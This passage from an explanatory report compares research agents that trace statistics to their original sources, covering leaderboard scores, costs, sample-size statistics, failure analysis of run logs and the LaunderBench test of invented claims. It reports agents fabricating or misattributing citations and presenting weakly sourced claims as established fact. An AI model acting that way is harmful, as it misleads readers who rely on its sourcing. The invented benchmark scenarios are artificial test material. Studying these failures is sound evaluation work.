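| Opus 4.5, low | Size | 0.537 | +0.082 |
| Opus 4.6, low | Generation | 0.514 | −0.023 |
| Opus 4.6, high | Effort | 0.553 | +0.039 |

With the steps taken in this order, model size accounts for most of the gap. The contributions of effort and model version depend on which is changed first. If Opus 4.5 is raised to high effort first, that step adds 0.011, and moving to Opus 4.6 then adds 0.005.

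Size mattered much less in some other model families. The next table compares models of the same generation at the same effort setting. Their makers don't disclose the models' sizes, so "larger" means the higher tier in the maker's range.

| Larger model | Smaller model | Effort | Scores | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | High | 0.553, 0.549 | $0.53, $0.46 |
| Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 0.514, 0.504 | $0.24, $0.27 |
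| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Low | 0.537, 0.475 | $0.43, $0.36 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Low | 0.475, 0.455 | $0.36, $0.10 |
| Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Medium | 0.468, 0.466 | $1.64, $0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Low | 0.445, 0.373 | $0.09, $0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Low | 0.463, 0.498 | not given, $0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | Low | 0.351, 0.363 | $0.14, $0.04 |

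The larger model won six of the eight comparisons, three of them by 0.01 or less. Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro, and at the same low setting it also beat the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.498 to 0.445.

Newer models weren't reliably better. At low effort, OpenAI's models fell from 0.496 for GPT-5 to 0.428 for GPT-5.1, 0.411 for GPT-5.2 and 0.351 for GPT-5.4, before GPT-5.5 recovered to 0.487. Claude Opus 4.8, whose best score was 0.502, scored below Opus 4.6 at every effort setting. FutureSearch doesn't explain these drops. Newer models may do less work at a setting with the same name. GPT-5.1 cost $0.04 per task at low effort, about a sixth as much as GPT-5. But GPT-5.2 cost slightly more than GPT-5 and scored lower than GPT-5.1, so that can't be the whole explanation. FutureSearch also tuned the agent software on this benchmark, so the software may be better suited to the models it had at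 the time.

Models have improved over a longer period. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the 2025 paper's live test, scored 0.452 on the June 2026 leaderboard, about 0.10 below the leader.

### Effort settings

An effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation for Claude's version, describes it as a trade-off between thoroughness and token use. FutureSearch warned in March 2026 that in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the setting affects not only reasoning but also how many tool calls the model makes and how much it cross-references, and that on low effort the model may ignore instructions. A Claude agent on low effort may therefore stop at a source that only repeats the statistic because it made fewer searches, even if it could recognize the original source.

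| Model | Low | Medium | High | Cost, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.514 | 0.532 | 0.553 | $0.24 to $0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.504 | | 0.549 | $0.27 to $0.46 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.537 | | 0.548 | $0.43 to $0.46 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.493 | 0.474 | 0.502 | $0.24 to $0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.540 | $0.23 to $0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.496 | 0.486 | 0.481 | $0.25 to $0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.445 | | 0.478 | $0.09 to $0.23 |
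| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.498 | | 0.479 | $0.10 to $0.14 |

Six of these eight models scored higher on high effort than on low, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly lower on high effort and cost about 50% more. In May 2026, FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit* summarized another of the company's posts as showing that more reasoning tokens help Claude but not GPT or Gemini. The June scores don't fit that pattern, because GPT-5.5 gained more from high effort than Opus 4.6 did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained.

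The 2025 paper included a simpler version of this comparison, with a model's separate thinking stage turned on or off. On the live web, this changed the score by only 0.01 for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Bosse and colleagues allowed Claude only 2,048 tokens of thinking, and their agent software prompted the non-thinking versions to write out a thought before each action. The test therefore compared two ways of prompting a model to reason, and is weak evidence of what a much larger budget would do. The researchers also found that longer runs weren't generally associated with higher scores.

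### What a better score costs

The useful configurations are those that no other configuration beats on both cost and score. This set, called the Pareto frontier, contains eight of the 37 configurations on the June leaderboard.

| Configuration | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, low | $0.02 | 0.373 |
| GPT-5.1, low | $0.04 | 0.428 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | $0.09 | 0.445 |
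| Gemini 3 Flash, low | $0.10 | 0.498 |
| Opus 4.6, low | $0.24 | 0.514 |
| GPT-5.5, high | $0.36 | 0.540 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | $0.46 | 0.549 |
| Opus 4.6, high | $0.53 | 0.553 |

Spending $0.10 instead of $0.02 raises the score by 0.125. Spending another $0.43 raises it by only 0.055. A higher price does not always bring a higher score, since Opus 4 cost $1.64 per task and scored lower than Gemini 3 Flash.

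Whether the extra $0.43 is worth paying depends on the cost of a failure. If a person has to trace the claim by hand after each failure, at a cost of $5, the more expensive agent pays for itself when it succeeds at least 8.6 percentage points more often ($0.43 divided by $5). If an undetected wrong source would cost $100, a difference of 0.43 points is enough. To make this calculation, the team would have to measure both agents' source-tracing scores itself.

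These costs, and the scores, have also changed between analyses. FutureSearch's *LLM Cost vs. Accuracy*, an earlier analysis of the same benchmark, put Gemini 3 Flash on low effort at about $0.05, half the June figure. It gave low-effort scores of 0.531 for Opus 4.6, against 0.514 in June, and 0.549 for Opus 4.5, against 0.537. FutureSearch doesn't say whether the tasks, the software or the runs had changed. Configurations whose scores differ by 0.01 or 0.02 could easily swap places at the next update.

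The leaderboard doesn't define its cost column. For its newer forecasting benchmark, FutureSearch excludes the cost of search and hosting. It also excludes the model calls that write search snippets, which made up 15% to 77% of the billed total, with the largest shares for the cheapest models. If the same exclusions apply here, the cheap agents would cost more in use than the leaderboard shows.

Comparing runtimes requires similar care. The leaderboard lists 73 seconds for Opus 4.6 on low effort and 183 seconds on high, but these are estimated from the number of steps. *How Much Does Deep Research Cost?* (FutureSearch, February 2026) reported measured wall-clock times of about 130 seconds and 6 minutes for the same two configurations, and warned that FutureSearch's rate limits with each provider affected such times.

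FutureSearch has a commercial interest in these results because it sells research agents. Its research tool, everyrow, uses Gemini 3 Flash at the lower two effort levels and Opus 4.6 at the highest. Both models are on this leaderboard, and FutureSearch notes in its articles on cost that they are on or near the frontier. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and FutureSearch has given some advice that goes against its interest. In June 2025, it recommended ChatGPT as the default research tool and saw no strong argument for most users to build their own agents.

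### The same model in different software

Bosse and colleagues' comparison of commercial products is the clearest evidence that a score depends on both the model and its software. In spring 2025, they asked 11 products the benchmark's questions through the products' ordinary web interfaces. ChatGPT with o3 and web search did best. It beat OpenAI's slower Deep Research and the agent that Bosse and colleagues had built, both of which also ran on o3.

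Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, did better in the simple agent than in Anthropic's products, perhaps because those products apparently couldn't read PDFs. In the simple agent, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about equal. Comparing only the products would have made o3 look like a much better model for research, when most of the difference came from the software.

The products sold for long research jobs had no consistent advantage. Perplexity's standard product beat its Deep Research mode, while Gemini Deep Research beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with search. Claude's Research mode was slightly ahead of Claude with ordinary search, but FutureSearch attributed the difference to noise.

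Bosse and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT with o3 tended to check its answers before finishing. They suggest that a system prompt may have encouraged this, and that OpenAI had probably trained o3 to use its internal search tool, but they didn't test either explanation by switching the habit on and off. The habit would plausibly help in source tracing, where the agent must check whether the page it found took the claim from somewhere else.

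The comparison has several limits:

- Each product answered each question once, so a lucky search could change a result.
- The products used the live web and answered only 66 of the 89 instances. Bosse and colleagues don't say how many of those were source tracing.
- The team may have missed some of the errors that crept in when the products reformatted their answers.
- When ChatGPT offered two answers side by side, they "always picked the right one". This presumably means the one on the right of the screen. If it means the correct one, it gave ChatGPT an advantage that no other product had.

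The products have also changed since then, so the ranking is no guide to what to buy in December 2026.

Search quality can also matter as much as the choice of model. In BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of pages, Chen found that a better search engine raised accuracy and reduced the number of searches. More reasoning usually raised accuracy too, but it used more tokens, as Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) note in summarizing those results. A team with a limited budget might therefore try a better search engine before a larger model.

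### Models without a score

The newest models on the June leaderboard are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The leaderboard has no results for Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, Sonnet 5 or 5.5, Haiku 5.5, the Fable models, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, or any Gemini model after 3.1. The best score of 0.553 therefore shows what a good agent could do in early 2026, and current agents may well do better.

FutureSearch has tested some of these models on forecasting questions, which agents answer by researching a stored set of pages. Claude Opus 5 had an error of 0.120, compared with 0.132 for Opus 4.8, 0.135 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.142 for Sonnet 5. The Claude models ran on a very high effort setting and GPT-6 Astra on a low one, so the ranking partly reflects effort. Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 is fairer because both used the same setting, though Opus 5 had a later training cutoff.

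OpenRouter (2026), a company that sells access to many models, tested four models on DeepSearchQA, whose 900 questions each require a complete list of answers. The four included Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. OpenRouter varied the search provider and allowed up to 1, 5 or 25 rounds of searching. The best result by mid-August was 77.0%, from Opus 5 at high effort with the search provider Parallel and up to 25 rounds. An agent that does well on this test can search persistently, which source tracing also requires, but the test doesn't measure whether it can tell an original source from one that repeats its figure.

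### How much 11 claims can show

Even exact source-tracing scores from the 2025 paper would separate the models only crudely. Suppose a model gets 7 of the 11 instances right, a score of 0.64. If those instances are a random sample of similar claims, a Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result. With $n$ instances, an observed score $\hat p$, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is

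$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a model traces 7 of 11 claims correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.35 to 0.85. The leaderboard would have about 21 source-tracing instances if the proportions had stayed the same, and with 13 of those correct, the interval would still run from 0.41 to 0.79.

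Comparing two models takes far more instances. Suppose their true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level (this chance is called power). If each model gets its own set of claims, the number needed per model is about

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, this gives about 390 claims per model. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. A test with right-or-wrong answers would need more than 240,000 claims per model to separate 0.553 from 0.549, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

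### Why repeat runs don't replace more claims

Bosse and colleagues ran each agent twice on every instance, which gave 22 source-tracing answers per model. Treating these as 22 separate claims would be a mistake. If an agent gives the same answers both times and gets 7 of 11 right in each run, the second run adds no information about other claims, but calculating the interval from 14 right out of 22 would still narrow it to between 0.43 and 0.80.

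A score varies for two reasons. The agent may do different things when it runs again, and a different set of claims may be easier or harder. Repeat runs average out only the first kind of variation. With $n$ claims and $r$ runs of each, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nr}}$$

where $B$ is the variance between claims in the agent's chance of success, and $W$ is the average variance between runs of the same claim. Take an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half of all claims and 10% of the time on the rest. Then $B$ is 0.16 and $W$ is 0.09. One run of 11 claims has a standard error of 0.151. A second run reduces it to 0.137, and a hundred runs to 0.121. One run of 22 claims reduces it to 0.107, so 22 answers on 22 claims are worth more than 1,100 answers on 11.

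Repeat runs can still show how consistent an agent is. When FutureSearch ran a Claude Opus 4.6 forecasting agent twice on the same 1,367 questions, both runs had an average error of 0.130, but the agent sometimes searched quite differently on the same question. One question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-stalled environmental bill. In one run, the agent made 17 searches without finding that Brazil was about to host a climate summit. In the other, it found this with a broader search.

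Someone using an agent to trace claims can run it twice and check by hand when the runs return different sources. At the June prices, two runs of Gemini 3 Flash on low effort cost about $0.20, less than one run of Opus 4.6 on low effort. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both can return the same page that only relays the statistic.

### Comparing models claim by claim

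A team can do better than the 390-claim estimate by giving both models the same claims and comparing their answers claim by claim. Some claims are so easy or so hard that every agent gets the same result, so they don't help to distinguish two models. Only the claims that exactly one model gets right affect a paired comparison.

If $D$ is the share of such claims and $\Delta$ is the difference between the models' success rates, the number of shared claims needed is about

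$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{D - \Delta^2}{\Delta^2}$$

To detect a difference of 0.10, the team needs about 230 claims if the models disagree on 30% of them and about 150 if they disagree on 20%. If the models' successes are unrelated, they disagree on about half of the claims, and the number needed goes back to 390.

FutureSearch's forecasting results show the benefit of comparing models on the same questions. Claude Opus 5's error was 0.011 lower than Opus 4.8's, a difference significant at the 0.1% level even though the models' 95% intervals overlap (0.113 to 0.128 for Opus 5 and 0.125 to 0.139 for Opus 4.8). FutureSearch tested the difference with a paired bootstrap, which resamples the questions many times and recalculates the difference between the models on each sample. The large number of questions (2,386) helped make the result significant.

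Even with paired results, a set of 11 claims can reveal only large differences between models. With one run each, a model must lead by at least six claims for the difference to be significant under the standard exact test, and a six-claim lead is enough only if the model loses none of the disagreements. If it loses one, it must win at least eight. Any difference smaller than 6 out of 11, or about 0.55, is therefore inconclusive.

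FutureSearch does not publish confidence intervals or paired results for the Deep Research Bench leaderboard. As a rough guide, if all 169 tasks had right-or-wrong answers and two agents disagreed on a fifth of them, a gap would have to be about 0.07 to be statistically significant. Partial credit on many of the tasks probably lowers this threshold somewhat. Opus 4.6's lead over Haiku 4.5 would be significant by this estimate, but its lead of 0.051 over Opus 4.8 at high effort would not, and neither would Gemini 3 Flash's lead of 0.053 over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.6 at all three effort settings, which makes bad luck in a single run a less likely explanation. But all three settings used the same tasks, which may have suited Opus 4.6 better.

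Searching the whole table for surprises makes chance findings more likely. The 37 configurations form 666 pairs, and if all the configurations were equally good, about 33 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. The top configuration has probably also had some luck, so its score will tend to fall on new tasks. A team should choose the two or three comparisons it cares about before it runs the test.

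Most of the cost of a larger test would come from finding the claims and having two people trace each one, which the team would pay for only once, however many models it tests. Running the models would cost much less. At the leaderboard's average cost per task, 390 claims would cost about $207 with Opus 4.6 on high effort and $39 with Gemini 3 Flash on low.

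## Finding out why an agent failed

A score of 0 means either that the agent returned the wrong page or that the test rejected a correct one. To find out which, and what went wrong, someone has to read the run log, which records the agent's searches, page reads and reasoning.

### The CyberSeek case

An early example is FutureSearch's blog post *Deep Research* (February 2025), which compared OpenAI's Deep Research tool, launched that month, with Perplexity's tool of the same name. One question asked for the original source of the claim that the United States needs "over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers". The starting page credited the claim to CyberSeek, a source of job-market data. A later version of the post, *How Deep Research Agents Fail*, identifies that page as a story by the news site SecurityWeek.

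OpenAI's tool couldn't read the interactive map on CyberSeek's website. It reported that it was reading more, which FutureSearch took to mean that it kept failing to load the map. It mentioned job-postings data from Lightcast, a labor-market data company, but didn't fully investigate it. It then stopped and answered that the original source was the claim itself. Perplexity's tool continued for many steps and returned Lightcast, which FutureSearch counted as correct.

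FutureSearch attributed the difference to persistence, and thought a person would also have kept going because the claim was so unlikely to be its own source. This doesn't explain why one tool persisted and the other didn't. The post shows only one run of each, so a second attempt could have produced a different result. FutureSearch also describes this as a rare question that Perplexity's tool got right and OpenAI's got wrong.

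Both answers look less impressive when compared with the starting page. SecurityWeek's *225,000 More Cybersecurity Workers Needed in US* credits CyberSeek in the same sentence as the claim, so OpenAI's tool missed a credit that was on the page it was given. The next sentence names the three organizations behind CyberSeek: a program of the US standards agency NIST, the training body CompTIA, and Lightcast. Perplexity's tool could have found the right name without leaving the page.

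Lightcast is also a debatable answer. CompTIA's *Cybersecurity career opportunities outpace supply, new CyberSeek data reveals* (2024), a press release, puts the shortage at 225,200 workers. SecurityWeek gives the same figure and quotes a passage that appears word for word in the release. Under the rule Bosse and colleagues later published, the natural answer would be the release or a CyberSeek page with the figure, because Lightcast is a company, not a web address. An agent that found the release might have failed this question despite giving a good answer.

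### Six common failures

Bosse and colleagues read many logs by hand, and several of the failures they describe matter for source tracing. With short prompts, agents often stopped as soon as they could, especially o3 and DeepSeek-R1. On tasks with a single solution, agents didn't compare sources unless told to. An agent like this will stop at a page that only repeats a statistic, because it doesn't check where the page got the figure.

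Other agents do consider whether a page is the original source but judge wrongly. Bosse and colleagues saw a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent decide that a document was the original source of a claim, when a little thought about the organization behind it would have ruled this out. They attribute perhaps 5–10% of the top models' failures to false positives, in which an agent wrongly concludes that it has found a correct solution. That estimate covers all eight task types, and the share could well be higher in source tracing, where every instance requires a judgment about whether a page is original.

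Agents also tend to search using the question's wording. All the leading models sometimes put long queries in exact-match quotation marks, and those searches returned nothing. In the CyberSeek case, "over 200,000" is SecurityWeek's wording, so an exact search for it would miss CompTIA's release.

An agent may repeat a search because it can't get to the data it needs. When FutureSearch asked for the UK's excess deaths per million by the end of 2023, Perplexity's tool ran nearly the same search six times and kept finding the same four or five sources. The answer was in an interactive chart and the dataset behind it. The tool identified these as the place to look but couldn't find a way to access them.

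A log may also show that the agent found the right page early but cited the wrong one in its answer. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) describes a search for the origin of a widely cited projection of the cost of cybercrime. OpenAI's tool found the PDF from Cybersecurity Ventures, the correct source, but credited Statista, a website that compiles statistics. The tool may have lost track of the PDF or rated Statista the better answer.

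The table lists the signs of each failure and a test that would help confirm it.

| Failure | Sign in the run log | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a relay | The agent opens a page that credits an earlier source, then answers without looking for it | Ask the agent where that page got the figure, and let it continue |
| Accepting an implausible origin | The agent calls a page original although its publisher couldn't have produced the figure | Show the agent that page and the accepted source, and ask which publisher produced the figure |
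| Searching only in the question's wording | Every query reuses the same phrases and returns copies of one story | Supply one query with the producer's name or the unrounded figure |
| Giving up on an unreadable page | An error or an empty page comes just before the answer | Give the agent the page's content as plain text |
| Repeating searches | Near-identical queries return the same results | Reject repeated queries and ask for a different approach |
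| Forgetting a page already seen | The agent searches again for a page it has found, or leaves it out of its final reasoning | Show it the page's address and key passage again before it answers |

Each test makes one change and reruns the agent from just before the failure. Bosse and colleagues say that establishing causes would require partial reruns of this kind, which they left to future work. Each test also needs reruns without the change, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt anyway. Suppose four of five runs succeed with the change and one of five succeeds without it. If the change had no effect, five successes in ten runs would still split at least this strongly in its favor about 10% of the time.

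### Classifying single steps

Reading hundreds of logs by hand takes too long, so Bosse and colleagues tried to automate part of the work. They drew up a list of 15 failures in three groups:

- **Thoughts:** for example, drawing a wrong inference, trusting a poor source or missing the point of the task
- **Actions:** for example, inventing a detail in a search query, repeating a search or forgetting information
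- **Observations:** a blocked page, garbled text or a missing page

They then had o3 check the logs for one type of failure in one step at a time. For example, they might ask o3 only whether the agent's second thought contained a hallucination (invented information). This was much more accurate than giving o3 the whole log and asking for a list of problems, which produced many false alarms and missed most of the real failures.

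Checking every step separately is expensive, so the team analyzed only six models, with 16 to 32 logs for each agent. It considered only three of the checks reliable enough to report. The table shows the percentage of steps with each failure.

| Model | Hallucination | Repeated tool call | Forgotten information | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.9% | 4.4% | 11.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 1.1% | 19.8% | 9.0% | 10.5 |
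| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.9% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 13.1 |
| Mistral Small | 3.9% | 10.7% | 16.2% | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 1.4% | 23.6% | 11.1% | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 1.4% | 17.5% | 17.1% | 14.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo made memory errors in more than a third of its steps. DeepSeek-R1 rarely repeated itself, but it stopped after about four steps, so it had few chances to. These are all old models, and their rates are weak evidence about current ones.

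Bosse and colleagues also used a linear regression to test how well the three failures predicted task scores. Forgetting was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of −0.843 (p = 0.014), and the only one significant at the usual 5% level. Hallucination had a coefficient of −0.653 (p = 0.055) and repeated tool calls −0.165 (p = 0.626). The regression explained about a tenth of the variation in scores, with an R-squared of 0.093 on the data used to fit it and 0.129 on separate test data.

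The coefficients are hard to interpret. Task scores run from 0 to 1, but the model's intercept is −2.142, and the three negative coefficients would lower its predictions further. The researchers presumably transformed the scores or the failure rates, but they don't say how.

Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting may not have caused the low scores. A difficult instance can lead to both a low score and a long log, which gives the agent more to forget. GPT-4 Turbo, which forgot the most, was also one of the weakest models, and the regression did not control for model or task. The regression also pooled the task types, and forgetting might matter less in source tracing, where the agent needs to remember one page, than in tasks that require a long list of findings.

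### Finding the step that mattered

A mistake in a failed run isn't necessarily the reason it failed. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 logs from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 research tasks. They divided each log into spans, stretches of work with a single goal. Two language models proposed spans that might contain harmful errors, and human experts made the final decisions. Failed searches and guesses that the agent later dropped didn't count as errors in themselves. Even so, 36.9% of the successful runs contained at least one error.

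When an agent fails, the cause is often an early, poorly supported conclusion that it later treats as fact. Wang and colleagues found that errors were relatively rare while agents searched and much more common when they made decisions or wrote the answer. Gaps in the evidence were the most frequent error, but runs were more likely to fail when the agent missed a check or fixated early on one candidate. In a source-tracing log, the step to check is therefore the one where the agent first treats a page as the original.

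Language models have trouble finding that step. Wang and colleagues gave four models 1,000 of the logs and asked them to identify the spans with errors. The models located the first error in only 10–16% of logs. The researchers then tried a more structured method that lists the claims the agent relied on, checks each against the evidence in the log, and traces which later steps depended on unsupported claims. This raised the range to 20–24%, but no model exceeded 12% on the 400 harder logs. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer ones may do better.

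A program can sort some citation errors by type without judging the agent's reasoning. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined six research agents on 100 questions chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations. If a cited page didn't support a claim, their software checked everything else the agent had retrieved. It counted the claim as misattributed if another page supported it and as fabricated if none did. Misattributed claims ranged from 7.5% of the total for OpenAI's agent to 21.4% for Salesforce's, and fabricated claims from 9.8% for Perplexity's to 15.1% for Grok.

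Source tracing allows an even simpler check, because the team already knows which page the agent should have found. A program can search the log for each address on the accepted list:

- If no accepted page appears, the agent's searches failed or the frozen web lacks the page.
- If one appears in the search results but the agent never opened it, the agent chose the wrong results to read.
- If the agent opened an accepted page and returned a different one, it misjudged the page, forgot it or couldn't read it.

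A team should count these outcomes on its own test instead of using percentages from other kinds of research tasks. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) attributes over 39% of failures in about 1,000 research reports to writing the report and over 32% to retrieval. Source-tracing answers require almost no writing, so the mix of failures will be different.

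### When the test is at fault

Logs can also reveal mistakes in the test. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents were relatively more likely to fail. Two judge models then read the logs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked every task themselves.

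They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 models, an agent could be expected to pass an average of 20.8% of the tasks five times in a row, or 40.0% when the faulty tasks were excluded. These averages imply a five-in-a-row pass rate of under 2% on the faulty tasks.

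The judge models caught most of the faulty tasks but also flagged sound ones. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty tasks and 12 that the researchers considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 faulty tasks and 9 sound ones. A team that deleted every flagged task would therefore lose many sound ones. People don't always agree either. Amazon researchers who separately reviewed the 50 tasks by hand reached the same verdict on 41.

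Faults in a benchmark can also raise scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-Bench Airline, because some tasks require no change to the database. The 13 real models average only 20.8%, although the two figures may come from different versions of the test. An agent that always answers "not found" would similarly be marked correct on claims with no findable origin.

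Kirgis and colleagues instructed their judge models to blame the test only if the agent followed the policy, reasonably did what the customer asked, and failed because of a problem in the task or its answer key. In source tracing, this means blaming the test only if the agent followed the question's definition of an original source, returned a page that contains the claim, and most likely scored zero because of the accepted list, the stored pages or the way the test matches addresses. If an agent returned CompTIA's release in the CyberSeek case, there would be a good argument that the test was at fault. There would be no such argument for OpenAI's tool, because a page that credits its figure to CyberSeek is not original under any reasonable definition.

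To find faulty instances, a team can start with those that almost every agent fails. Bosse and colleagues' live-web test had 22 attempts at each instance, so a 5% success-rate threshold would select those with at most one success. The team should also read some logs of successful attempts to catch faulty instances that are too easy.

### Checking one failed run

Someone with a single failed run can work through these checks in order. The first three look for faults in the test or its records and are usually quicker than interpreting the agent's reasoning.

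1. Read the page the agent returned. If it contains the claim and fits the question's definition, check the accepted list before blaming the agent.
2. Open the accepted page with the agent's own tools. If the page is missing or unreadable, the agent had little chance of succeeding.
3. Make sure the log is complete. It should include the full prompt, the search results, the text of each page as the agent received it, and the grading decision.
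4. Search the log for the accepted page by address and by title, to see whether the agent never found it, never opened it, or opened it and returned something else.
5. Find the first step at which the agent treated its answer as settled. Read what evidence it had by then, and compare the log with the signs in the table of failures.
6. Rerun the agent from just before that step, at least five times with one correction and five times without. If the corrected runs do no better, look for an earlier mistake.

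## Testing with invented claims whose origin is known

With real statistics, annotators can never be sure they have found the earliest source, and a model may have learned the answer in training. Inventing the claims avoids both problems. The benchmark's designer writes every page, so they know which one came first and which ones copied it, and because the subject is made up, no model has been trained on it.

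LaunderBench uses invented claims whose origin is known, but it measures something slightly different from source tracing. Jiao and colleagues give a model five pages about an invented subject, ask it a question and ask how well established the answer is. The model has to notice when all five pages depend on one weak source. Jiao and colleagues call it citation laundering when the model instead presents the claim as established fact because several pages repeat it.

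### The scenarios

In one scenario, the question is about the melting point of Karneth bronze, an invented alloy. Four of the five pages look authoritative, give 924 °C and describe the figure as well established. All four cite the fifth, a blog post by someone who melts scrap in a garage furnace and has "no actual data to back this up". GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was well established because it was "widely documented across multiple sources".

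The 100 scenarios cover 20 subject areas, such as the founding years of towns and the heights of monuments. Their citations take three shapes:

- In a linear chain, the pages cite one another in sequence until they reach the origin (34 scenarios).
- In a star, every other page cites the origin directly, as with Karneth bronze (33 scenarios).
- In fake corroboration, two chains look independent but end at the same origin (33 scenarios).

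Of these scenarios, 96 have a matched control, in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. For Karneth bronze, the records are a laboratory's measurement report and a certified registry entry. A model should accept the claim in the control and doubt it in the weak version. In a third version, the origin is still weak, but a page that cites it carries an editor's note warning that the figure is unverified. This version tests whether a model can follow an explicit warning.

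Claude Opus drafted the scenarios, and a program arranged the citations. Automatic checks rejected drafts in which a page revealed the setup, a page other than the origin contained independent evidence, or a name or value had already appeared in another scenario. A draft then passed only if GPT-5.5 reported no knowledge of the subject and confirmed that the origin was weak, that the other pages expressed no doubt, and that they all led back to the origin. Together, the checks rejected about 40% of first drafts.

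### Two scores

A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, classifies each answer as presenting the claim as established, hedging it, tracing it to a weak origin or not committing to it. The laundering rate is the share of weak-origin scenarios in which the answer presents the claim as established.

A model that doubted everything would have a perfect laundering rate of 0. Jiao and colleagues therefore also calculate a discrimination score from the matched pairs:

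$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - w_i)$$

The number of pairs is $n$. For pair $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if, in the control, the model calls the claim established, and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is defined the same way for the weak version. The table shows both scores for three invented models with five pairs each.

| Model | Weak claims accepted | Controls accepted | Laundering rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
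| A | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

Models B and C have the same laundering rate, but only B can tell a well-supported claim from a weak one.

### Results for twelve models

Jiao and colleagues ran the main test in early July 2026, so it doesn't include the newest models.

| Model | Laundering rate | Controls accepted | Discrimination |
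|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
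| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The last five models almost never laundered a claim and still accepted most of the controls. Sonnet was the most cautious, partly because the invented pages use placeholder web addresses ending in ".example", which it gave as a reason in 13 of its answers to the controls. When Jiao and colleagues removed the request to assess the strength of the evidence, Sonnet accepted 94 of the 96 controls and still laundered no claims.

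The models with high laundering rates could follow the warning in the editor's note. With the note, no model described more than 4% of the weak claims as established. Without it, 79% of the laundered answers from the six models with the highest rates cited agreement among several sources as a reason to believe the claim.

Linear chains were generally the hardest shape. GPT-4.1 laundered 33 of 34 linear scenarios, 22 of 33 fake-corroboration scenarios and 7 of 33 star scenarios. Stars may be easier because every page names the same source, but each shape used different claims, which could also explain some of the gap.

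### When only the links change

The main test changes several things at once. The weak version has a single origin, which is often also a page whose writer admits to guessing. A model could therefore do well by spotting the admission, without following any citations.

To separate the two, Jiao and colleagues made 100 further pairs in which every page is written in the same neutral style and the origins are dated registry entries with no sign of weakness. The two versions in each pair differ only in two citations, so that all the pages depend on one entry in the first version and on two entries that don't cite each other in the second.

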